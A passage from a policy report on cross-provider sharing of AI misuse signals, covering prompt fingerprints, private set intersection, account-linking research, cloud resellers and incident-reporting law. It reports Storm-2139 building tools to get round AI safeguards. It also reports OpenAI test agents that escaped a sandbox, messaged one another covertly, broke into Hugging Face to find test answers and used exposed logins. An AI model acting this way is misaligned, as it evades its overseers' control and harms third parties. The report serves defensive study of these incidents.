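All of these formats are poorly suited to describing misuse that consists of prompts. A STIX pattern can find an exact phrase, but a user can reword a request, and the evidence may be a series of 20 questions that are each harmless alone. A provider receiving a warning would need to know which model the user had used, what the requests could achieve together and whether the model had complied. It would also need to know which of the sender's rules the user had broken and whether a person had reviewed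 the case. Companies could add these fields to STIX, which allows extensions. Agreeing on their meaning would be harder, since companies may require different amounts of evidence before labelling a case "high confidence".

#### Fingerprints of prompts

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose a way to share the gist of a malicious prompt without its text. The three Microsoft researchers designed it for a company whose own AI services cannot show one another customers' prompts for privacy reasons. The system works in four steps:

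1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with labels.
2. A language model turns the remaining text into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values.
3. The system keeps only the sign of each number, recording 1 for positive and 0 for negative.
4. It randomly flips some of these bits and sends the result to the other services, which compare it with fingerprints of their own prompts.

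Steps 3 and 4 are necessary because other researchers have reconstructed text from ordinary embeddings. A privacy setting determines what share of the bits is flipped. Under the paper's formula, a setting of 2 flips about 12 per cent of them.

The fingerprints scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means no missed matches and no false ones, while an older technique scored 0.77. In a larger test, they linked attacks correctly 79.2 per cent of the time, which was 93 per cent as often as a version without the privacy protection.

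Rival companies could use the same method only if they adopted the same embedding model and redaction rules. Because the fingerprints identify prompts rather than people, two strangers who copied a jailbreak from the same forum would look alike. A recipient who suspects what someone asked can also fingerprint the guess and check whether it is close to the shared fingerprint. The random flips make prompts harder to reconstruct, but fingerprints of similar prompts must remain similar enough to match.

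### Why hashing an email address is not enough

Suppose provider A has a list of suspects and wants to know which of them also use provider B. If A sends their email addresses, B learns about every suspect, including people who have never used its service. A could instead send hashes of the addresses, which B could compare with hashes of its own customers' addresses.

But B could guess the addresses by taking a billion from old data leaks and hashing each one, which would reveal every suspect whose address is on the list. Phone numbers are even easier to guess, because there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers. The FTC warns that a computer can now reverse a hashed US Social Security number this way in seconds.

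The FTC has brought cases over companies sharing hashed personal data. It alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook could then tell which of its users had sought counselling. A hashed list of suspected criminals could expose people in the same way.

The two providers could mix a shared secret key into every address before hashing it. An outsider who stole the list without the key could not test guessed addresses against it. But both providers need the key for their hashes to match, so each could still test guesses against the other's list.

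### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection solves this by giving each provider a secret that the other never learns. The standard version relies on the fact that powers can be applied in either order. For example, raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 5 gives the same result as using 5 first and then 3.

In the small example below, provider A suspects Ana and Ben, and provider B suspects Ben and Cleo. Hashing turns each email address into a number. A's secret power is 3 and B's is 5. After every calculation, the providers divide by 47 and keep only the remainder.

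| Step | Ana (A's list) | Ben (A's list) | Ben (B's list) | Cleo (B's list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider hashes its entries | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Each raises them to its own secret power | 28 | 27 | 8 | 14 |
| They swap lists and raise again | 2 | 42 | 42 | 18 |

Ben's number goes from 3 to 27 to 42 in A's list, and from 3 to 8 to 42 in B's. Both routes raise 3 to the 15th power, so they end at the same number. No other number appears in both lists. If B returns A's numbers in the order A sent them, A can tell that 42 stands for Ben.

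A has also seen the number 14, which stands for Cleo. A can guess her address and hash it to 12, but it cannot check the guess without B's secret power. With numbers this small, A could try every power. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method can recover the secret power in a practical amount of time.

#### What leaks

Each provider learns how long the other's list is and which accounts match. Finding matches is the purpose, but a company also learns from each match that one of its customers uses a rival.

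A dishonest provider could add people it doesn't suspect to its list. If B included all its customers, it would learn which of them A suspected. If it added addresses it had bought, it could also learn whether A suspected people who had never used B's service. The mathematics cannot prevent this, so the providers would need to limit the size of lists and let an auditor check where the entries came from. They should also choose new secrets for every comparison so that they cannot recognise the same coded entry from one month to the next.

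The method also finds only exact matches. A stray capital letter in an email address produces a different hash, so the companies must first agree on how to write each entry. A suspect who uses a different address at each provider will not match.

#### What it costs

Matching takes little computing. Suppose A compares 10,000 suspects with all 10 million of B's customers. Each entry needs two calculations, or about 20 million in total. If each calculation takes a tenth of a millisecond, one processor core finishes in a little over half an hour. At 32 bytes per entry, B's coded list takes up only 320 megabytes. Legal review and staff to investigate the matches would cost far more than the computing.

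#### Counting matches and comparing several lists

If B shuffles A's numbers before returning them, A learns how many entries match but not which ones. Two providers could use this version to count how many of the people they have banned also have accounts at the other company. This would supply the missing estimate of how often misuse involves more than one provider, without identifying anyone.

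Six developers comparing lists in pairs would need 15 comparisons. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a method for larger groups, intended for institutions such as universities and hospitals that face the same attackers. The method reveals an entry only if at least a chosen number of members have it, and each member learns only which of its own entries qualified. With a threshold of three, a customer whom only one AI provider had flagged by mistake would not be revealed to the others.

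### Research on detecting misuse across accounts

Most published research is about finding linked accounts at a single provider. It is still relevant to sharing because a provider that receives a tip about one account has to find the others in its own records. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that monitoring cannot reliably stop a task split across accounts that the provider cannot link, and that the provider needs better identity evidence or a way to make new identities costly.

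#### Grouping similar requests

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for cyberattacks split among many accounts. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack. About 99 per cent of traffic goes through with negligible delay.

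The researchers hid simulated attacks in ordinary conversations with coding agents and chatbots:

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Grouping | 66% | 1.5% |

An attack counted as detected if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it. Grouping clearly helped, but a large provider could not tolerate blocking 1.5 per cent of harmless conversations, or 150,000 out of every 10 million. Real attacks are also much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the advantage of grouping shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic. The monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

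The system also caught users who tried variations of the same jailbreak from different accounts. This suggests that sharing between providers could help, since someone who reuses a jailbreak across accounts at one company may well try it at another.

#### Timing

Each account in a large group can look ordinary on its own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tries to detect such groups using only the times at which each request arrived and its answer finished.

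Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next request from another account. The accounts together never have more than eight requests running at once, and the number stays close to eight. For 40 unrelated customers, the number would vary much more.

Khilar planted simulated groups in three separate hours of real traffic from Chutes, a public AI platform, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts in each hour. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the method ranked all other accounts by how likely they were to belong to the group. Within 20 minutes, a random member of the group had at least a 94 per cent chance of ranking above a random outsider. This held for four ways of sharing out requests, one of which copied an honest company's set-up.

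Honest companies can also rotate requests among their accounts, so timing alone cannot distinguish them from distillers. Khilar calculates that if honest groups outnumber distillation campaigns ten to one, only 9 per cent of alarms from a blind search would be correct. The real traffic contained one group of 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. A program was almost certainly distributing the requests among them in turn, but Khilar could not tell who ran it or whether they were doing anything wrong.

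Khilar therefore recommends starting with accounts found through other evidence. A tip from another provider could identify some of them. If OpenAI told Anthropic about several accounts in a campaign, Anthropic could use timing to look for the rest in its own logs, and neither company would have to share records of ordinary customers' activity.

#### Unreliable labels

Providers may not know how accurate their detectors are. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) created artificial records for an imaginary AI company, including misuse spread over several accounts, and trained a detector on them. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no missed misuse and no false alarms, the detector scored 0.993 when compared with the truth, but 0.313 when compared with the labels that the company's review team would have had.

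The low score came from mistakes and gaps in the labels, not from the detector. Artificial data are probably tidier than real records, so 0.993 doesn't show how well the detector would perform in practice. The difference between the scores still matters for sharing, because a label such as "confirmed misuse" may look authoritative to the company that receives it, even if the sender's reviewers were often wrong.

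### False alarms at one provider and at two

A detector with the error rates of the earlier blacklisting example catches 90 per cent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. That is fairly good. For comparison, Khilar cites a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for classifiers that providers now use against distillation. At a provider with 10 million accounts, 200 of them malicious, the detector correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged accounts are malicious.

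Now suppose that this provider and another can match 1 million users who have accounts at both, and that 100 of these users are malicious. Both companies' detectors have the same error rates, and the companies act only if both flag the user. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the companies will act against 81 of the malicious users (90 per cent of 90 per cent of 100) and about one innocent user (0.1 per cent of 0.1 per cent of the rest).

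Treating the two providers' errors as independent is a strong assumption, because a toxicologist may ask both models the same alarming questions, and the companies may train their detectors on similar examples. If half of the 1,000 or so people wrongly flagged at one provider are also flagged at the other, the number of false alarms rises to about 500.

| | One provider | Two, independent mistakes | Two, half of mistakes shared |
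|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts or matched users | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Malicious | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 81 | 81 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 10,000 | About 1 | About 500 |
| Flags that are correct | 1.8% | 99% | 14% |

If two providers' detectors make mistakes independently, a second flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 900, but if they share half of their mistakes, it less than doubles those odds. The value of a second provider's flag therefore depends less on how accurate its detector is than on whether it uses different evidence. A flag for alarming prompts at one company and a flag for a stolen card at the other are much more convincing together than two flags for the same prompts.

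Requiring two flags misses 19 of the 100 malicious users, while one detector alone would miss 10. It also does not catch malicious users whose accounts the companies cannot match, or those who divide a task so carefully that neither detector flags them.

### Bans, review, appeals and deletion

A provider that automatically banned everyone its own detector flagged would ban about 55 innocent customers for every malicious one. Banning only those flagged by two providers would affect almost no innocent customers if the detectors' mistakes are independent, but six for every malicious one if half the mistakes are shared. The companies can find out which is closer to the truth by having staff check a random sample of users with two flags. Of 50 such users, nearly all should prove malicious in the first case, but only about seven in the second. Until the companies do this check, they have no good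 basis for automatically banning users on shared flags.

Double flags are more useful for deciding whom to review first. At ten minutes each, checking all 10,180 of one provider's flagged accounts would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Checking the 581 double-flagged users in the worse case would take less than 100 hours.

Reviewers should reach a view from their own company's records before they see the other company's conclusion. If a reviewer agrees mainly because the other company seemed sure, the second opinion adds little, but the other company may mistake it for independent confirmation. During the review, a provider can restrict the account's riskiest functions or ask for proof of identity. Anthropic already requires some suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those that fail. Honest customers can usually pass such a check, but some may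 lack suitable documents.

If the companies record each successful appeal with the signal that caused the flag, they can also see how often they are wrong. This count will be too low, because many people will switch services instead of appealing. A company that reverses a ban can mark its STIX record as revoked, but the format doesn't require the others to delete their copies or reopen their own bans, so the companies would have to agree to that separately.

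Deletion dates should depend on the type of signal. An internet company may reassign a home network address within days, and a phone company may give an abandoned number to a new customer, so old records can implicate the next user. Email addresses usually stay with one person for longer. After a private set intersection, both providers can immediately delete the coded lists and keep only the matches.

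If everything about a cleared user, such as a toxicologist, is deleted, the same detector may flag them again next month. The provider that wrongly flagged the account could keep a short note that it had investigated and cleared it, without the prompts.

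## Cloud hosts, resellers and stolen credentials

A developer can compare its suspects with a rival's only if it knows who its own customers are. When people use a model through a cloud platform, the developer may have neither their names nor their prompts. If someone uses a stolen credential, such as a password or an API key, even the cloud host has the victim's name instead of the thief's.

### Who sees what on a cloud platform

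Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft all offer other companies' models through their cloud platforms. Each host manages customers' accounts and billing, but the platforms differ in who keeps prompts and who reads the suspicious ones.

AWS customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 or its successors must first change a setting to let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic requires human review for access to these models, but AWS does the reviewing and does not pass the text to Anthropic. Software checks all this traffic, and AWS staff may read what it flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic.

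In June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts with the developers of certain models. According to InfoQ (2026), cloud security researcher Chris Farris objected that Amazon's platform was valuable because it was a "neutral place between companies and model providers". AWS had dropped the requirement by November. This gave customers some privacy but cost Anthropic the chance to check whether a campaign on its own service was also running on Amazon's.

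In August 2026, Google Cloud, by contrast, required Fable 5 customers to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and also kept its own copy for up to 30 days. For most other models, Google may log prompts for up to 90 days if its software detects suspicious activity. Customers with a separate master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Microsoft employees may read a sample of a customer's prompts after software detects signs of abuse, though approved customers can have storage and human review turned off. For Claude, Microsoft handles sign-in, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts. Flagged text can go to Anthropic's safety staff, according to InfoQ (2026).

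| Model and host | Who manages the customer's account | Prompts kept for abuse checks | Who reviews flagged prompts | Does the developer get prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on AWS | AWS | All, for up to 30 days | AWS | No |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google | All, for up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft | Microsoft | Some, after signs of abuse | Microsoft | No |
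| Claude on Microsoft | Microsoft | Varies, and some customers can choose none | Anthropic | Yes, because it runs the model |

AWS and Google first contact a customer whose use looks abusive, and may suspend one who does not respond or fix the problem. Neither company commits, on its abuse-monitoring page, to telling the developer or another host about a suspension. If OpenAI bans a fraudster who then opens a Microsoft account, OpenAI will not see the new prompts, and Microsoft may not know about the ban. Companies could share this information under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all parties to it.

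### Resellers

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, told the US Commerce Department that resellers often hold the customers' contact and payment details and guard them because they are valuable. The host may see only the reseller's account.

AWS makes account holders responsible for what their users enter. If a company builds a chatbot on Amazon's platform and one user asks for malware, AWS emails the company, which has to find that user. The company can do this only if it recorded who sent each request. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of logs, but they may prefer to store nothing.

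Without such logs, the host has to tolerate the misuse or cut off everyone who uses the reseller. For example, banning the reseller that Anthropic traced through its proxies would have affected all the reseller's customers.

### Omnibus accounts

Stockbrokers also trade for many clients under one name. A foreign broker that is not a member of a US exchange can open an "omnibus account" with a US broker and send all its clients' orders through that account. The foreign broker saves the cost of separate accounts and avoids giving its client list to a competitor. The US broker and the exchange see one very active customer. If one of the foreign broker's clients is manipulating a share, their orders are mixed with everyone else's.

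US brokers must identify the people who own or control a company that opens an account, according to *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. When that company is a foreign broker, the requirement covers its owners but not its clients.

A regulator has to ask the foreign broker who the client is. In futures markets, the CFTC can issue a "special call" for the names and positions of the traders behind an account. If the broker does not answer, the CFTC can restrict it to closing its existing positions, which would hurt all its clients. In other cases, the regulator may need help from its counterpart abroad under the IOSCO memorandum. If the client is another broker, the regulator has to ask that broker the same question.

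A court can also freeze an account before anyone knows who is behind it. In February 2013, someone bought about $90,000 of call options on the food company Heinz the day before it announced a takeover, and their value rose to more than $1.8 million. The trades had gone through a Zurich account at Goldman Sachs, which told the SEC that it did not have direct access to the owner's identity. The SEC sued "certain unknown traders" and got a court to freeze the account. That October, two Brazilian brothers agreed to pay nearly $5 million to settle the case.

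A developer or host could write a version of the special call into its contracts with resellers. The reseller would have to identify the customer behind a flagged request within a few days or lose access to the model's riskiest functions. The contract would also have to require the reseller to keep logs, since it couldn't rely on a legal duty like the one brokers have to record each client's orders.

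### The Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to produce illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to identify the account it is using. Anyone who copies the key can use the account, and the owner may have to pay for that use. The thieves had collected keys exposed on public websites.

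Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that the company calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote software to get round the safeguards on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Others adapted the software and sold access to users, who made sexual images, including some of celebrities who had not consented.

#### How Microsoft traced the group

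In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, much as the SEC had sued the unknown Heinz traders. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. When the case became public in January, people on channels Microsoft was monitoring began guessing who the defendants were. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers blaming others, and some people in the channels published the lawyers' personal details.

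In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said the lawsuit had helped it learn more about the group. However, suspects who accuse one another are unreliable witnesses, and Microsoft did not publish all the evidence it used to confirm the identities.

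By then, Microsoft had a preliminary injunction and control of the website, but no final judgment. It was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

#### What other companies could have added

The campaign had targeted several companies' AI services, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025). Microsoft's logs could show misuse only on its own platform. Other providers could have searched their own logs for the group's network addresses and for requests with the same unusual structure, since users of the same software would probably leave similar traces. Payment companies might have helped connect the sellers' online aliases to real people.

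Comparing lists of account names would have done more harm than good, because the names belonged to the victims. The keys would not have matched either, since each works at only one provider. But someone who accidentally publishes one company's key may publish another's in the same file, so the most useful warning might have been where the thieves were finding keys. Other providers could then have cancelled any of their own keys exposed there.

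Microsoft sued about five months after its discovery, and in its public account it does not mention warning competitors in that time. The Frontier Model Forum announced its agreement a month after Microsoft named the defendants. A similar case would now fall under both the agreement and the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, since using stolen keys is plainly unauthorised access.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

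In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Providers would collect each customer's name, address, telephone number, payment details and network addresses. They would also report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A US provider would be responsible for its foreign resellers' compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024).

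The public comment period ended on 29 April 2024. Two years later, the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed the government as processing the comments. The identity checks are based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The provision on reporting AI training was based on a Biden order that Trump revoked in 2025.

A separate rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced US chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

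The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access to GPUs has a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could expose a shell company that rents a cluster to train a model, but it would not affect a fraudster who rents a single chip.

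Developers also verify some customers, but their checks do not always apply on cloud platforms. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for customers who do security work, but Google Cloud does not support it. When Google first offered Claude 3, it sent customers' access requests to Anthropic for approval, according to a post on Google Cloud Community's *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*. This at least let Anthropic know who was asking to use its model.

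#### Cost, privacy and displacement

The Commerce Department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition called this far too low, citing a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. A provider with 10,000 foreign customers would spend $390,000 at the department's rate and $5 million to $45 million at the banks'. The banks' figures are probably a poor guide, because a bank's review of a business client can involve much more than checking an identity document. But $39 also seems too low for checking a company with several layers of foreign owners.

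The coalition's privacy objection is stronger. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, so a rule aimed at foreigners would lead it to collect Americans' documents too. With fines of up to $250,000 per violation, most providers would rather collect too many documents than too few, and thieves would have reason to target what they stored.

The coalition also predicted that customers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. Criminals would have the most reason to move, and US companies and investigators would then lose sight of them. This concern applies less to the most capable models, which only a few companies offer, than to ordinary servers, which customers can rent almost anywhere.

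A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded in 2023 that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of US infrastructure. The Storm-2139 case shows one reason, since the stolen keys belonged to real customers who could have passed any check. Identity checks are more useful against someone who opens hundreds of accounts, because each account needs a convincing identity. The best case is therefore for checking only customers who rent large clusters or want access to models with fewer safeguards.

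### Open-weight models on rented computers

A cloud host may run an open-weight model as a service, in which case customers' prompts pass through its systems. Microsoft processes the prompts for models it hosts this way but does not share those prompts with the models' developers. A host may also monitor open-weight models less closely. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the 30-day storage of flagged traffic, perhaps because anyone can download them and avoid monitoring.

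Alternatively, the customer can rent a computer, copy the model onto it and run it with software of their choice. The host then knows who pays, which chips the customer is using and for how long, how much data enters and leaves, and which network addresses the computer contacts. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a download of that size from a site that distributes models would be a clue to what the customer is running.

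A cloud host does not routinely see the prompts or answers, and the model's developer sees nothing at all. A chip that is busy all night could be screening medicines or writing fraudulent messages. Heavy use of many linked chips can suggest training, so the Internet Infrastructure Coalition somewhat overstated the problem when it told the Commerce Department that hosts "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and cannot tell when someone is training a model. A host may be technically able to inspect the memory of an ordinary rented machine, but that would break the promise of privacy its business depends on. Some customers rent machines with encrypted memory, which even the host cannot read.

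Hosts therefore depend on outside evidence. A hospital under attack may trace the traffic to a rented computer, or Anthropic may ban a customer and send the host the payment details. The host can check whether the same person is renting its machines and close the account if its terms allow. It usually cannot confirm what the person did with the model, so it relies more on the other company's evidence than would a provider that has its own record of the prompts.

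## Reporting AI incidents to authorities

When a cloud host suspects a customer of wrongdoing, it may have only part of the evidence, while companies it has never dealt with have the rest. Financial firms that suspect a customer must report to an authority, which can compare reports from different firms. AI developers also have some reporting duties, but these mostly concern harm involving their own models, not suspicious customers.

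### Suspicious-transaction reports

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, trading venues and brokers must look for signs of insider trading and manipulation. If they have a reasonable suspicion, they must notify their national regulator without delay. In the report, they identify the customer, describe the orders or trades, and explain what looked wrong. The report can cover cancelled orders and failed attempts. The regulator forwards it to the regulators of any other venues involved.

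Firms must also keep records for five years on cases they examined and decided not to report. A regulator that later uncovers a scheme can check whether a broker had noticed it and why the broker did not report it.

US brokers report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's FinCEN in suspicious activity reports. They generally have 30 days to file after first detecting the facts that prompt a report, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. The law protects them from civil liability for reporting and forbids them to tell the customer.

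Suppose the trader in the earlier example bought call options through one broker and drove up the share price through another. The first broker reports a customer who made $10 million on options that expired the same day. The second reports a customer who bought heavily before the close and sold at a loss the next morning. Neither broker learns of the other's report, but an investigator who finds the same name in both can reconstruct the scheme.

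This works only if both brokers suspect something. It can also produce more reports than anyone can read closely, since firms can be penalized for failing to report but rarely for reporting too much. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports from all kinds of financial firms in the 2023 fiscal year.

AI providers have no general duty to report customers they suspect of crimes. US online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, and AI companies send reports there. But a provider that suspects a customer of fraud or of writing ransomware usually decides for itself whether to tell anyone.

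### What AI developers must report

#### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting duty applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
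- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

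The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

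The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. The office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Even these copies may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the office will produce an annual summary without names.

The law does not provide for warning other developers. If Anthropic reported that a model had evaded its monitoring in a new way, OpenAI might first learn of it from an anonymous summary up to a year later.

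#### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 so that it largely follows California's text, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, as Ziosi and others (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California law into practice.

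The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

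A voluntary code of practice turns "undue delay" into deadlines. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They also promise to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

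| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Much the same | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | No fixed number of days in the Act, 2 to 15 days under the code |
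| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from records requests | Largely follows California | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
| Must the authority warn other developers? | No | No | No |

The distillation campaigns would probably not count as incidents under any of these laws because, as far as the published facts show, they injured nobody and the distillers did not take the models' weights. The Chinese dating fraud and the Kenyan political posts would not meet California's definition either. Sharing information about most coordinated misuse therefore remains voluntary.

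#### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 lets California designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. A developer can then follow those rules instead, even if they do not require it to send California a report. This would spare companies from reporting twice, but California might have to request information about incidents from the federal government.

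### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. One of the sandbox's few outside connections was a service that fetched software packages. The agents exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models, to look for answers to the test.

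The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date | What happened | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package service | OpenAI tells JFrog, the service's developer, about the flaw |
| 8–13 July | Agents use a different flaw to reach the internet, then break into Hugging Face | No warning from OpenAI, which has not connected its tests to the intrusion |
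| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Hugging Face says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI reads about the intrusion | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity linked to the test | OpenAI sees no connection to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and they compare evidence |
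| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | OpenAI informs the public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had contained the intrusion and fixed the flaws, but did not know whose model was responsible. It suggested a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The intruder was actually a group of agents that OpenAI itself was running.

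Hugging Face had also tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted security teams.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public statement of 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is consistent with the later timeline but could suggest that OpenAI found the problem sooner than it did. The relevant alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and six days after the break-in ended. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI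 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

A week after its first statement, OpenAI said the agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services during the attack, using login details already exposed online. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly.

#### What a shared channel would have changed

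OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July and connected their investigations the same day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found. Its investigators had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents stored files. This is an example of account linking with unusually good evidence, since few other organisations would have had a reason to recognise that server name.

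If Hugging Face had been able to send those details confidentially to the leading AI developers on 14 July, OpenAI could have recognised its own server and identified its agents up to six days earlier. It might then have stopped the tests before the activity that set off the alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had no such channel under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement because it is not a member. Its public notice did not include the server name or the account.

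A warning on 14 July would have come too late to prevent the break-in, which had ended the day before. OpenAI itself had better chances to prevent it. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, its responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. They fixed the flaws they knew about and let testing resume two days later, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

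Sharing those early signals could still have helped other companies. A developer that learned in June that agents were using a package server as a message board could have searched its own test systems for the same behaviour. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed cases of their own models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems.

#### Why California did not require a report

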